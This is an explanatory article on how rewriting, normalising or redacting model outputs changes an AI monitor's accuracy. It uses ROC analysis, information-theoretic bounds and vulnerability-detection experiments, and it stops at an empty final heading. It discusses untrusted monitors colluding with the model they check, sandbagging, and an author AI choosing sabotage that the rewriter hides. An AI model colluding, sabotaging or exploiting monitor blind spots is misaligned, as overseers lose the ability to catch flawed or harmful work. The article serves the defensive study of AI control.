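# What Paraphrasing and Redaction Cost an AI Monitor in Accuracy

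## Why rewrite what a monitor reads, and what can go missing?

An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's output and scores how likely that output is to be harmful or flawed. Developers use monitors to check code, shell commands and long records of autonomous work, which models produce faster than people can read. When the monitor and the model it checks are closely related, or are the same model, the two might cooperate. One proposed remedy is to rewrite the output before the monitor reads it, but the rewrite can lose details that the monitor needs to find flaws.

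### From output to audit

In the basic setup, one model, the author, produces a piece of work, and the monitor reads it and returns a score, say from 0 to 100. A person audits, or carefully reviews, outputs that score above some threshold, and the rest pass. Some monitors run before an action takes effect and can block it, while others read the record afterwards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a pipeline of the second sort in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. A prompted Claude Opus 4.5 read at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands that the coding agent Claude Code produced for over 90% of staff, and raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed what remained. Each week, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April, when Anthropic assessed the risks of a newer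 model, Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers were reading about 50 such transcripts a week.

An AI can produce too much output for people to read it all. OpenAI, in a post on monitoring models' reasoning, called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Reviewers' attention also wears out. Claude Code can ask its user's permission before it acts, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If a model reads the outputs first, people can focus on the few that look worst.

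### Why distrust the monitor?

A monitor has to understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it, so developers tend to want their most capable model for the job, which is often the author itself or a sibling. But if a developer cannot rule out that the author would slip sabotage into its work, they cannot easily rule out that a second copy, acting as monitor, would deliberately let the sabotage pass. Such a monitor is called *untrusted*. *Collusion* means that it passes an output it could have flagged, because it recognises the author or cooperates with it. So far, collusion is mostly a hypothetical worry. Anthropic judged it "unlikely" for Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, some of them picked at random, and found few important misses. Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as monitor would overlook another copy's bad behaviour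 and saw nothing concerning, though these tests were small, probably not very realistic, and graded largely by another Claude model. A milder failure with similar consequences does occur, without any scheming. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presents the same action in a new one.

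Recognition and cooperation both depend on something in the output that the monitor can pick up. If another program or model restates the output first, the monitor never reads the author's exact wording, and any cooperation that depended on that wording fails. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, apply this reasoning to self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers, which is easier to measure than collusion and can stand in for it. They hide authorship by swapping words for synonyms, paraphrasing, and restyling code. Some kinds of leniency call for a different fix. Khullar and colleagues held the action fixed and changed only how the prompt presented it, so a developer can avoid the bias they studied by showing the unaltered output in a fresh context. Mahbub and Feng also note that a judge may stop favouring a rewritten answer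 because the rewrite made it worse. They checked for this and found little effect from swapping two words. Heavier rewriting could reduce the answer's quality more.

### Three rewrites of three lines

Here is an invented piece of code from a payments system, with a flaw in it.

```python
# Transfers of 10,000 or more need a second approval
if amount > 10000:
    require_second_approval(transfer)
```

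The flaw is a single missing character. Under the rule in the comment, a transfer of exactly 10,000 needs a second approval, but the code uses `>`, which only catches larger amounts, instead of `>=`. Anyone who knew this could make repeated transfers of exactly 10,000 without a second approval.

*Paraphrasing* restates text or code in other words or another form, with the meaning meant to stay the same. A careful paraphrase of the sample might be:

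```python
# A second person must approve any transfer of at least 10,000
if not amount <= 10000:
    ask_for_second_approval(transfer)
```

"Not at most 10,000" is the same condition as "more than 10,000", so the flaw remains. A paraphraser could also turn the code into an English sentence. Either way, a model usually has to interpret the original and restate it.

*Normalisation* applies fixed rules, such as reformatting the code, renaming variables or stripping comments. It involves no judgement about meaning, and the same input always gives the same result:

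```python
if v1 > 10000:
    f1(v2)
```

*Redaction* removes parts of the input or replaces them with placeholders. A rule that hides every number would give:

```python
# Transfers of [NUMBER] or more need a second approval
if amount > [NUMBER]:
    require_second_approval(transfer)
```

(Stripping comments removes text too, so it sits on the border between normalisation and redaction. It counts as normalisation when it is one of a set of fixed formatting rules.)

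Redaction is already in commercial use, more to guard against persuasion than collusion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it wants to execute. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. The company acknowledges a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

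### Deleted, altered, or harder to read

Rewriting can delete a detail, alter it, or leave it intact but harder to read. These kinds of damage don't match the three kinds of rewriting one-to-one, and a single rewrite can cause several of them at once.

Deletion is the easiest loss to see. The normalised sample has lost its comment, which was the only statement of what should happen at exactly 10,000. The remaining code looks reasonable. A monitor might guess from experience with similar systems that the boundary is wrong, but it can't confirm this from the sample. The redacted sample has a subtler version of the problem. "Or more" conflicts with `>` only if both placeholders hide the same number, and the monitor cannot check that they do.

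Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) state in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that even a capable judge cannot recover, from its input alone, a distinction that the input does not contain. In one of their cases, an assistant was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A model judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was wrong only in relation to the passages, much as the flaw in the payments code is a mismatch between the comparison and the comment.

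Alteration gives the monitor a wrong version of the detail. Suppose the paraphraser had summed up the sample as "Transfers of 10,000 or more go to a second approver." This is fluent and close to the original, but false. The paraphraser resolved the conflict between comment and code in favour of the comment, so its description leaves out a flaw that is still in the code. I expect this is an easy mistake for a language model, which tends to produce the sensible version of what it reads. Unlike a placeholder, which shows that something is missing, an altered detail gives the monitor no sign that anything has changed. Alteration can also introduce a flaw into a description of sound code, causing a false alarm.

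Tests catch some of this. When Mahbub and Feng restyled code, they required the new version to match the original on every test case supplied with the problem. That check is sensible, but it misses changes that the test cases don't cover. If no test of the payments code includes a transfer of exactly 10,000, a rewrite that changes `>` to `>=` passes them all.

In the remaining kind of loss, all the information is still there but is harder to use. If the comment is put back into the normalised sample, the flaw is fully present, but the reader has to work out that `v1` is the amount and `f1` the request for approval before checking the comment against the comparison in the code. That takes a moment in three lines, but across several thousand lines and many files the same difficulty can hide the flaw in practice. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents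 in Vulnerability Analysis*, found that capable agents do miss vulnerabilities after rewrites that leave them in place. A better reader could in principle make up for this kind of loss, but not for a deleted detail that left no other trace in the input.

### Counting what the monitor catches

Measuring any of these losses requires a set of outputs whose quality is already known. The figures in the next few paragraphs are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

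Suppose a monitor reads 200 flawed outputs and 2,000 sound ones, and flags 140 of the flawed outputs and 100 of the sound ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of flawed outputs that it flags, is 140/200, or 70%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of sound outputs that it flags, is 100/2,000, or 5%. The monitor misses 60 flawed outputs, and auditors receive the 240 flagged outputs to read.

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor summary here. The monitor judges 2,040 of the 2,200 outputs correctly, or 93%. A monitor that never flagged anything would judge 2,000 correctly, or 91%, but would catch no flaws.

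The pair of rates also depends on the threshold. At threshold *t*, the detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that score *t* or higher, and the false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that do. Lowering *t* can only raise both rates or leave them unchanged. The same monitor might give these results:

| Flag scores of at least | Flawed outputs flagged (of 200) | Sound outputs flagged (of 2,000) | Detection rate | False positive rate |
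| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90 | 20 | 45% | 1% |
| 75 | 140 | 100 | 70% | 5% |
| 50 | 172 | 300 | 86% | 15% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. Each row of the table is one point on it. If a monitor flagged outputs at random, its curve would be the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, such as 5% detection at 5% false positives or 15% at 15%. The further the curve bends above that diagonal, the better the monitor separates flawed work from sound work.

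Now suppose that a developer paraphrases all 2,200 outputs, keeps the threshold at 75, and finds that the monitor flags 150 flawed outputs and 300 sound ones. Detection has risen from 70% to 75%, but the false positive rate has tripled to 15%, perhaps because the paraphrases read a little oddly and the monitor scored everything higher. Any monitor can catch more flawed outputs by flagging more outputs overall, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. On the original outputs, a threshold that produced the same 300 false alarms would have given a detection rate of 86%. At that false positive rate, paraphrasing lowered detection by 11 percentage points, so the monitor missed 22 more flawed outputs.

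Auto mode's classifier shows the same trade-off in a real system. It runs a fast filter, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. With both stages running, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage therefore cut false positives about twentyfold but lowered detection from about 93% to 83%. The detection figures are rough because they rest on only 52 dangerous actions. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed action is compared with an interruption.

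Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Khullar and colleagues had models judge whether code patches were correct, and the area fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.89 when the model rated a patch in the same turn it wrote it. However, the area averages over false positive rates too high for any audit team to accept. A rewrite might leave the area almost unchanged and still make the monitor catch noticeably fewer flawed outputs at false positive rates of 1% or 5%, the range in which it has to operate.

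Sample size limits what any such comparison can detect. With 200 flawed outputs, a measured detection rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about six points, so a drop to 67% could easily be chance. Scoring the original and rewritten versions of the same outputs usually reduces the uncertainty about the difference, because an output that is easy to catch in one version tends to be easy to catch in the other.

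## Must rewriting always make a monitor less accurate?

No rewrite can help a monitor that already makes the best possible use of the original output. Real monitors don't, so a rewrite can raise or lower their accuracy. The theory is still useful because it separates unavoidable losses of accuracy from those a better monitor would recover. It also gives a rough estimate of how far detection falls when a rewrite deletes the detail that reveals a flaw.

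### A monitor could do the rewriting itself

Write Y for the truth about an output (flawed or sound), Z for the original output and Z′ for the rewritten one. Suppose the rewriter works from Z alone, so that Z′ is independent of Y given Z. Statisticians draw this as a chain, Y → Z → Z′. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, then states that

I(Z; Y) ≥ I(Z′; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. In other words, processing an output cannot add information about whether it is flawed.

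Similar results hold for classification errors, which mutual information does not measure directly. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) gives one for the lowest average penalty for mistakes that any classifier can reach. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that the best possible classifier for processed data is wrong at least as often as the best one for the raw data.

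The same holds for the whole ROC curve, because a monitor that receives the originals can simulate any monitor that reads rewritten outputs. It runs the rewriter on each original, scores the result exactly as the other monitor would, and applies the same threshold. If the rewriter involves chance, as a language model usually does, the simulating monitor makes its own random draws, but each original still has the same probability of producing each possible rewrite. At every threshold, the two monitors therefore flag the same share of flawed outputs on average, and the same share of sound ones, so their ROC curves are identical.

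But running the rewriter first is only one way to use an original, and the best way must do at least as well. So at every false positive rate, the highest detection rate any monitor could reach from the originals is at least as high as the highest from the rewrites. The two rates are equal if the rewrite discards no information about Y, for instance if it only changes the spacing in a language where spacing has no meaning.

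In the payments example, a monitor that works well on comment-free code could be given the original and ignore the comment. It could also read the comment and catch the wrong comparison. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this relation, *Blackwell dominance*. One input dominates another if a decision-maker who has the first can simulate any decision rule that uses the second.

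All of this assumes the best possible monitor. A real monitor may be unable to use the original text well, may have less knowledge than the rewriter, or may withhold what it detects.

### How a rewrite can help

The simulating monitor needs access to the rewriter and the ability to use it. A model that reads an output once and returns a score may have neither. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give encryption as the extreme case. An encrypted message and its plain text can have the same mutual information with whatever a reader wants to predict, since unlimited computation would turn one into the other. But the encrypted message is nearly useless to any actual reader until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the transformation makes existing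 information easier to use without creating any.

Milder versions of this happen with ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained a language model to accept or reject loan applications based on summaries written as concise lists. When it received long, heavily hedged summaries from another model, it defaulted to accepting applications regardless of the applicant's finances, and its accuracy was 47.8%. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised accuracy to 65.2%, close to the 68.2% it reached on summaries like those it was trained on. Rewriting failed on another set of summaries, in which the other model had invented risk categories that were absent from the applications. Presumably the rewrites preserved the invented content.

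In this experiment, the reader rewrote the text for itself and kept the original. A developer who only wants clearer text can supply the rewrite alongside the original. The reason to take the original away is to prevent collusion.

Even a very good classifier can benefit from processing its input. Turgeman and Tirer study one that learns the average position of each of two classes from a limited number of examples, then assigns each new case to the nearer average. With many dimensions, the estimated averages pick up noise even from dimensions unrelated to the difference between the classes, and discarding those dimensions removes much of the noise. Turgeman and Tirer prove that for any finite number of training examples, some processing of this kind improves accuracy.

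The gain can be large. Suppose the two averages lie four standard deviations apart and the classifier learns from 50 examples of each class. By Turgeman and Tirer's approximate formula, it errs on about 14% of cases in 1,000 dimensions, but on about 4% after a suitable reduction to 100. A classifier that knew the true averages would err on 2.3% either way. This classifier learns from the processed data, whereas a developer usually uses an existing monitor and only writes a prompt for it. Turgeman and Tirer find a gain less surprising in that case, because processing should help a fixed model if it makes new inputs look more like the training data. The loan model is an example of this.

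A rewriter can also add knowledge of its own. Suppose it annotates the payments code with a rule from the company's written policy, which the monitor has never seen. The annotated version then contains evidence about the flaw that did not come from the original output, so the chain Y → Z → Z′ no longer holds and neither does the inequality. General knowledge, such as a list of dangerous functions, doesn't break the chain, because an ideal monitor would already know it, but it can still help a real monitor that doesn't. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested six weak monitors. All six had their largest area under the ROC curve when given added annotations computed by analysis tools, and five also had their highest detection rate at 5% false positives. Those annotations didn't replace any of the record, so the result is little evidence about rewrites that remove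 something.

Finally, the simulation argument is about what a monitor *could* do with the original, and an untrusted monitor may do less. It might be able to catch 70% of flawed outputs but catch only 20%, because it recognises the author and lets most of them pass. If a rewrite prevents the recognition, the monitor might catch 60%, even though the rewrite makes every output harder to judge and so lowers the most it could catch.

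### Measuring what a particular monitor loses

Mutual information takes no account of who is reading. Xu and colleagues proposed *usable information* instead, which counts information only to the extent that a restricted set of predictors can exploit it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues extended the idea to any measure of success, under the name *generalised V-information*. (Their own use for it is the steganographic gap, which compares readers who can decode a hidden message with readers who can't.) The formula is

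I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

where

U(Y | X, Z) = the maximum, over all d in V, of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

For a monitor, the symbols mean the following:

- Y is the truth about the output, flawed or sound.
- X is what the monitor has in any case, such as the description of the task.
- Z is the output whose usefulness is in question.
- d is a decision procedure, which turns what the monitor reads into a response such as "flag" or "pass".
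- V is the set of procedures that the monitor can carry out, given its abilities and computing budget.
- u is the utility function: u(Y, c) is the value of response c when the truth is Y.
- E is the average over cases.
- U(Y | X) is the best average value the monitor can reach without seeing the output.

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no single best procedure. I and U also depend on V and u, which the paper writes as indices.) The set V must satisfy *optional ignorance*, meaning that it includes procedures that give a fixed response whatever Z contains. Usable information is then never negative, because the best procedure can ignore an unhelpful input.

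For example, the illustrative monitor from the ROC table read 200 flawed outputs and 2,000 sound ones. Suppose a caught flaw is worth 1, a false alarm is worth −0.25, and passing an output is worth 0. Flagging outputs that score 75 or more catches 140 flaws and raises 100 false alarms, for a total of 140 − 25 = 115. Thresholds of 90 and 50 give totals of 85 and 97, so 115 is the best the monitor can do if it must choose among these three thresholds. Without the outputs, its best option would be to flag nothing, for a total of 0. The usable information in the originals is therefore 115 over all 2,200 outputs.

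The *cost* of a rewrite is the usable information that the monitor loses:

cost = I(Z → Y | X) − I(Z′ → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X, Z′)

The term for deciding without the output appears on both sides and cancels. A negative cost means that the rewrite helped.

The simulation argument holds if, for every procedure d the monitor can apply to a rewritten output, V also contains "run the rewriter, then apply d". In that case, rewriting cannot make the monitor more accurate. A monitor meets this condition if it has the rewriter as a tool and the budget to use it, but may not if it reads each output only once.

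How much accuracy is lost depends on what the monitor is looking for, as well as on which monitor is used. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues encoded models' written reasoning with a simple cipher that shifts letters but not digits. Other models could still use the reasoning to predict the answers to maths and multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but they became much worse at spotting sentences in which the original model mentioned that it was being evaluated. By the same logic, a rule that hides every number might not reduce accuracy at all when the flaw is a missing permission check, but might reduce it a great deal when the flaw is a wrong limit.

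Experimenters can't observe the best procedure in V directly, so they estimate it by prompting a model and measuring how well it does, which may understate the model's abilities. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also note that a model might underperform deliberately, or *sandbag*. Sandbagging can make the measured loss of accuracy from rewriting too large or too small. For example, a monitor that colludes on the originals does badly on them, so the measured loss is too small and may even appear as a gain. To measure the loss without this distortion, a developer needs a monitor that has no reason to sandbag on either version.

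### How far a real monitor is from the best one

Rewriting changes the best performance a monitor could achieve, and it can also change how close a real monitor comes to it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues analyse this gap for monitors that read a model's reasoning to judge some property of its final answer. Their ideal monitor has the exact probability of each possible answer, given the task and the reasoning, and the correct judgement of each answer. It averages the judgements, weighted by the probabilities. A practical monitor only approximates those probabilities and judgements.

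The same mathematics applies to rewriting, with the rewritten output in place of the reasoning and the original output in place of the answer. It requires only that the rewrite add no information about the flaw beyond what is already in the original and the task. An ideal monitor reading a rewrite considers every original that could have produced it and works out what share of them is flawed. For the payments code with its comment stripped, some possible originals had the comment "10,000 or more", which makes the comparison wrong, and others had "more than 10,000", which makes it right. If the two are equally likely, even the ideal monitor can only give a 50% probability that the original is flawed.

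A practical monitor can go wrong in two places here. It may misjudge which originals are likely, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the *information gap*. Or it may be poor at recognising flaws even if it knew the original exactly, which they call *elicitation error*. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the practical monitor's. They prove that

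accuracy of the ideal monitor − accuracy of the practical monitor ≤ √(2ε)

and that ε is at most the information gap plus the elicitation error. The bound is loose. An ε of only 0.02 still allows a difference of 20 percentage points, so the result is more useful for locating errors than for predicting their size. A rewrite that puts code into a familiar form may reduce elicitation error, while one that drops comments leaves the monitor more to guess about the original.

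Using the model's own probabilities makes the information gap zero in their setting. This suggests that a copy of the author would be unusually good at guessing the original from a rewritten version. That would help it find flaws, but it might also help it recognise the author despite the rewriting.

They also work out when a practical monitor does better on the less informative of two inputs. Measure performance by log loss, which penalises a monitor for giving low probability to the truth, and call the monitor's *shortfall* the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best procedure in V. Their derivation, applied to a rewrite, gives

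change in loss = change in shortfall − change in usable information

So a rewrite that adds usable information can still make a monitor less accurate if the monitor's prompt is poorly suited to the new format. When accuracy drops after paraphrasing, part of the drop may come from a prompt that the developer wrote for ordinary outputs and never adjusted.

### When the rewrite deletes the decisive detail

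Deletion is simple enough to estimate with a formula. Let D be the monitor's detection rate on the originals at some threshold, and F its false positive rate at the same threshold. Suppose that every flawed output contains one decisive detail, and that the detail survives the rewrite with probability s. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Whether a detail survives has nothing to do with how easily the monitor would have caught the flaw.
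- If the detail survives, the monitor scores the output as it did before.
- If the detail is lost, the flawed output looks like a sound one and gets the scores that sound outputs get.
- The scores of sound outputs stay the same, so F does not change.

A share s of the flawed outputs keep their decisive detail, and the monitor flags a fraction D of these. The remaining 1 − s look sound, and the monitor flags a fraction F of them by accident. The new detection rate is therefore

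D′ = sD + (1 − s)F

With s = 0.8, a detection rate of 70% at 5% false positives falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57%. The monitor catches 114 of the 200 flawed outputs instead of 140, while auditors still have 100 false alarms to read. With the utilities from before, the rewrite lowers the best total from 115 to 89.

| False positive rate | Detection on originals | s = 0.9 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
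| 1% | 45% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 23.0% |
| 5% | 70% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 37.5% |
| 15% | 86% | 78.9% | 71.8% | 50.5% |

Rearranging the formula gives the loss as (1 − s)(D − F). Each point on the ROC curve loses a fraction 1 − s of its height above the diagonal, so a monitor that was only slightly better than guessing loses little accuracy. The area under the curve, A, becomes sA + (1 − s)/2. With s = 0.8, an area of 0.95 falls to 0.86.

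A test by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic values for s. They had a language model compare loan summaries with their paraphrases. A mild paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases, and a more aggressive one in 84%. If s took those values, a detection rate of 70% at 5% false positives would fall to about 68% with the mild paraphraser and 60% with the aggressive one. The 97% and 84% figures are only proxies for s, because the comparison counted damage of any kind, and a damaged summary may still contain the detail that matters.

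The same experiment allows a rough check of the formula. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden messages, a model rejected 67% of the bad applications when it read the originals and 59% when it read the aggressive paraphrases. If a rejection counts as a flag, these are detection rates, and the false positive rate on the originals was 29%. With s = 0.84, the formula predicts a detection rate of 61% on the paraphrases. This is within the margin of error, though the match may be partly luck. The false positive rate also fell, to 26%, contrary to the fourth assumption. The paraphrases tended to replace exact figures with vaguer wording, which weakened the signs of financial trouble that lead to rejections.

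Many flaws depend on more than one detail. The payments flaw is visible only if both the comment and the comparison survive. If each survives independently with probability 0.8, both survive with probability 0.64, and detection at 5% false positives falls to about 47%. If instead either of two details were enough to reveal a flaw, at least one would survive with probability 0.96, and detection would fall only to about 67%.

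The first assumption could also fail in either direction. If rewrites mostly lose small details whose flaws the monitor would have missed anyway, the formula overstates the damage. But an author that wants to sabotage its work and knows how the rewriter behaves can choose flaws that depend on exactly what the rewriter removes. For those flaws, s is close to zero even if its average over ordinary mistakes is high, and the detection rate falls nearly to the false positive rate.

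The second assumption leaves out details that survive rewriting but become harder to use. If rewriting also lowered detection among the surviving flaws from 70% to 60%, the overall rate would be 49% instead of 57%. This part of the loss depends on how well a particular monitor reads unfamiliar code or prose, so only experiments can measure it.

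## How much harder do flaws become to find when code is rewritten?

When six AI agents searched whole software projects for vulnerabilities, their successes fell by more than a third on average after the code was rewritten, even though every vulnerability was still there. Some rewrites barely reduced the performance of small models that check one function at a time. Rewriters also sometimes change what the code does, so the monitor evaluates a program that behaves differently from the one that will run.

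### A test on whole projects

Zhu and colleagues studied rewriting code as a defence against attackers who use AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. They had noticed that an agent could find a vulnerability in one version of a project and miss it in the next, although both versions did the same thing. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agent found a vulnerability before a developer moved a few lines into a helper function. After the change, it pursued a false lead until its budget ran out.

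To test the effect more widely, the researchers collected common edits from about 2,000 recorded changes to C and C++ code. They used the 21 most frequent, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function, replacing nested conditions with early exits, and taking a calculation out of a loop. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, paraphrased code in real projects by applying each edit without knowing where the vulnerability was.

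Each project came with an input known to crash it. After every rewrite, the researchers rebuilt the program, ran the project's own tests and tried the crashing input again. If any of these checks failed, the model had to redo the edit. The vulnerability was therefore still present in every version the agents searched, so the experiment measures how hard the code was to use, not the effect of deleting flaws.

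The agents received the code with no description of the vulnerability. They had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one, with a default budget of $2 or 100 steps per task. In the table, the name after each model is the software it uses to read files and run commands.

| Agent | Success on original code | Mean success on rewritten code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
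| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 32.8% | 20.4% |

The two strongest agents lost the largest shares of their successes, about 40% each, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 5. But both ran in Codex, which may account for some of the difference.

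The number of lines changed did not predict how much harder flaws became to find. Renaming parts of the code while keeping the old names as aliases changed a median of 7,215 lines and cut the average success rate by about 45%. Replacing raw memory pointers with objects that free their own memory changed only 368 lines but cut the success rate by about 63%. The same edit could help one agent and hurt another. Adding locks around data that several threads share raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3% to 30.0%. A developer who tests a rewriter on one monitor therefore learns little about its effect on another.

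Combining edits lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate further. It averaged 34.4% when the researchers applied three of the edits one at a time, 26.7% when they applied them in pairs, and 20.0% when they applied all three together.

Larger budgets recovered only part of the loss. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the most damaging edits, with budgets of $1 to $8 per task. Its success rate stopped rising at $2 on the original projects but rose until $4 on the rewritten ones, where it levelled off at about 42%, roughly 20 points below the rate on the originals. Greater reasoning effort helped less. With the budget fixed at $2, the highest success rate on rewritten projects at any effort setting was 33.2%.

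The researchers also examined 109 failed attempts. In 80% of them, the agent stopped after submitting an input that triggered no vulnerability, and in the rest it ran out of budget. Failed attempts were also shorter than successful ones. A monitor that failed in the same way would still return a score, so a developer could not catch the problem by looking for unfinished reviews.

### Comments, layout and names

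The 21 edits all change the structure of the code. Zhu and colleagues separately tested normalisation, which mostly changes the code's surface, on GPT-5.6 Sol. They applied six fixed rules common in earlier robustness studies such as *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud and colleagues, 2026).

| Rewrite by fixed rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformat | 66.7% |
| Turn if-else chains into switch statements | 65.0% |
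| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert code that never runs | 53.3% |
| Turn loops into functions that call themselves | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |

The differences in the upper half of the table could easily be due to chance, because the number of tasks seems small. The paper describes a selection of 186 tasks, but its count of changed lines covers only 17 or 18 samples for each of the 21 edits. Most of the success rates are also multiples of one-sixtieth, as they would be with 20 tasks and three attempts at each. If those were the numbers, there were three fewer successes out of 60 attempts when comments were removed, and two more when the code was reformatted.

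Monitors still need comments to find some flaws, despite this result. The vulnerabilities in this test are mostly memory errors that crash the program, and those are wrong regardless of the comments. But the flaw in the payments code is visible only if the comment is kept.

Renaming did the most damage of any single rewrite that GPT-5.6 Sol faced. The researchers attribute this partly to confusing names, which can mislead a reader. A normaliser would normally use neutral names such as `v1`. The damage was also largely reversible. In a further test, the agent had a separate budget for first rewriting the code to make it easier to analyse. When it knew which rule the researchers had used, this step recovered an average of 25.9 percentage points on fixed-rule rewrites. On the structural edits, it recovered only 3.5 points. A monitor with time to choose sensible names can undo a renaming, but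 it has no obvious way to tell which helper functions a rewriter added.

In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested models they had trained to classify single C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. When they replaced variable names, parameter names and text strings with placeholders such as `VAR0` and `PARAM0`, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions detected and the share of safe functions classified as safe, fell by only about 1%.

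The gap between the two results probably has more than one cause. An agent in a large project uses names to decide which of many files to open, while a classifier is given the whole function. Li and colleagues also used consistent placeholders that weren't misleading. Their models were far from perfect to begin with, with a balanced accuracy of about 74% for the smaller ones, so they may have made little use of names.

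Changes to layout show the opposite pattern. Reformatting made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, but removing line breaks lowered the performance of PDBERT, a small model, by about 6.9%. Line breaks in C and C++ rarely affect what a program does, so removing them took away almost nothing of substance. PDBERT had learned from code with line breaks, and most of the models did best on the format they were trained on. This loss is an example of the shortfall described earlier, in which a reader fails to use information that is still there. A developer who plans to normalise code could avoid much of the loss by training a monitor on the normalised format or choosing one suited to it.

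Training can also make a model less sensitive to deeper changes. Li and colleagues reversed comparisons, negated conditions and converted loops without changing what the functions did. The performance of UniXCoder, another small model, fell by only 0.1% on average. The researchers attribute this to a stage of training that rewards the model for treating slightly altered code consistently.

### Did rewriting cause the whole drop?

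Some of the drop in the agents' success may come from the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If accidents of layout make some versions of a project easier to search than others, this selection favours originals that happen to be easy, and almost any edit would tend to make them harder. Running the original again doesn't remove this bias, because its layout hasn't changed.

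One of their own tests fits the explanation that the originals were unusually easy. They did the reverse of four of the edits, for example copying shared functions back into every place that used them. If shared functions make a vulnerability harder to find, removing them should help, but success fell from 50% on the originals to between 0% and 33% after the reversed edits. The researchers conclude that the edit matters more than its direction. With only four tasks, the result is weak evidence either way.

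Selection is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The other five agents' results were not used to choose the tasks, yet those agents still lost 30% to 40% of their successes. They may have benefited from some of the same luck as GPT-5.6 Sol, since a layout that helps one model could help another. Choosing tasks without regard to whether an agent had solved them would give a cleaner estimate, but it would require many more tasks because agents fail on most of them.

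### Finding a crash and scoring an output

These agents had a harder job than a monitor does because they had to find the vulnerability and then build an input that triggers it. If an agent suspects the right function but can't make the program crash, it fails, whereas a monitor with the same suspicion could flag the code. The drop in successful crashes may therefore overstate the drop in a monitor's detection rate.

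The agents could also open files, run the program and try again after a mistake, which many monitors cannot do. A monitor that reads an output once has less chance to recover from a confusing rewrite.

Every project in the test contained a vulnerability. The agents never had to judge sound code, so the experiment has no false positive rate and their success rates aren't points on an ROC curve. Rewriting might make a monitor flag more code whether or not it is flawed, and this test would not show that. The flaws were also accidental mistakes by ordinary programmers. An AI trying to sabotage a project could choose something subtler than a memory error, and rewriting might then reduce detection by more or less than it did here.

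### Verdicts and explanations

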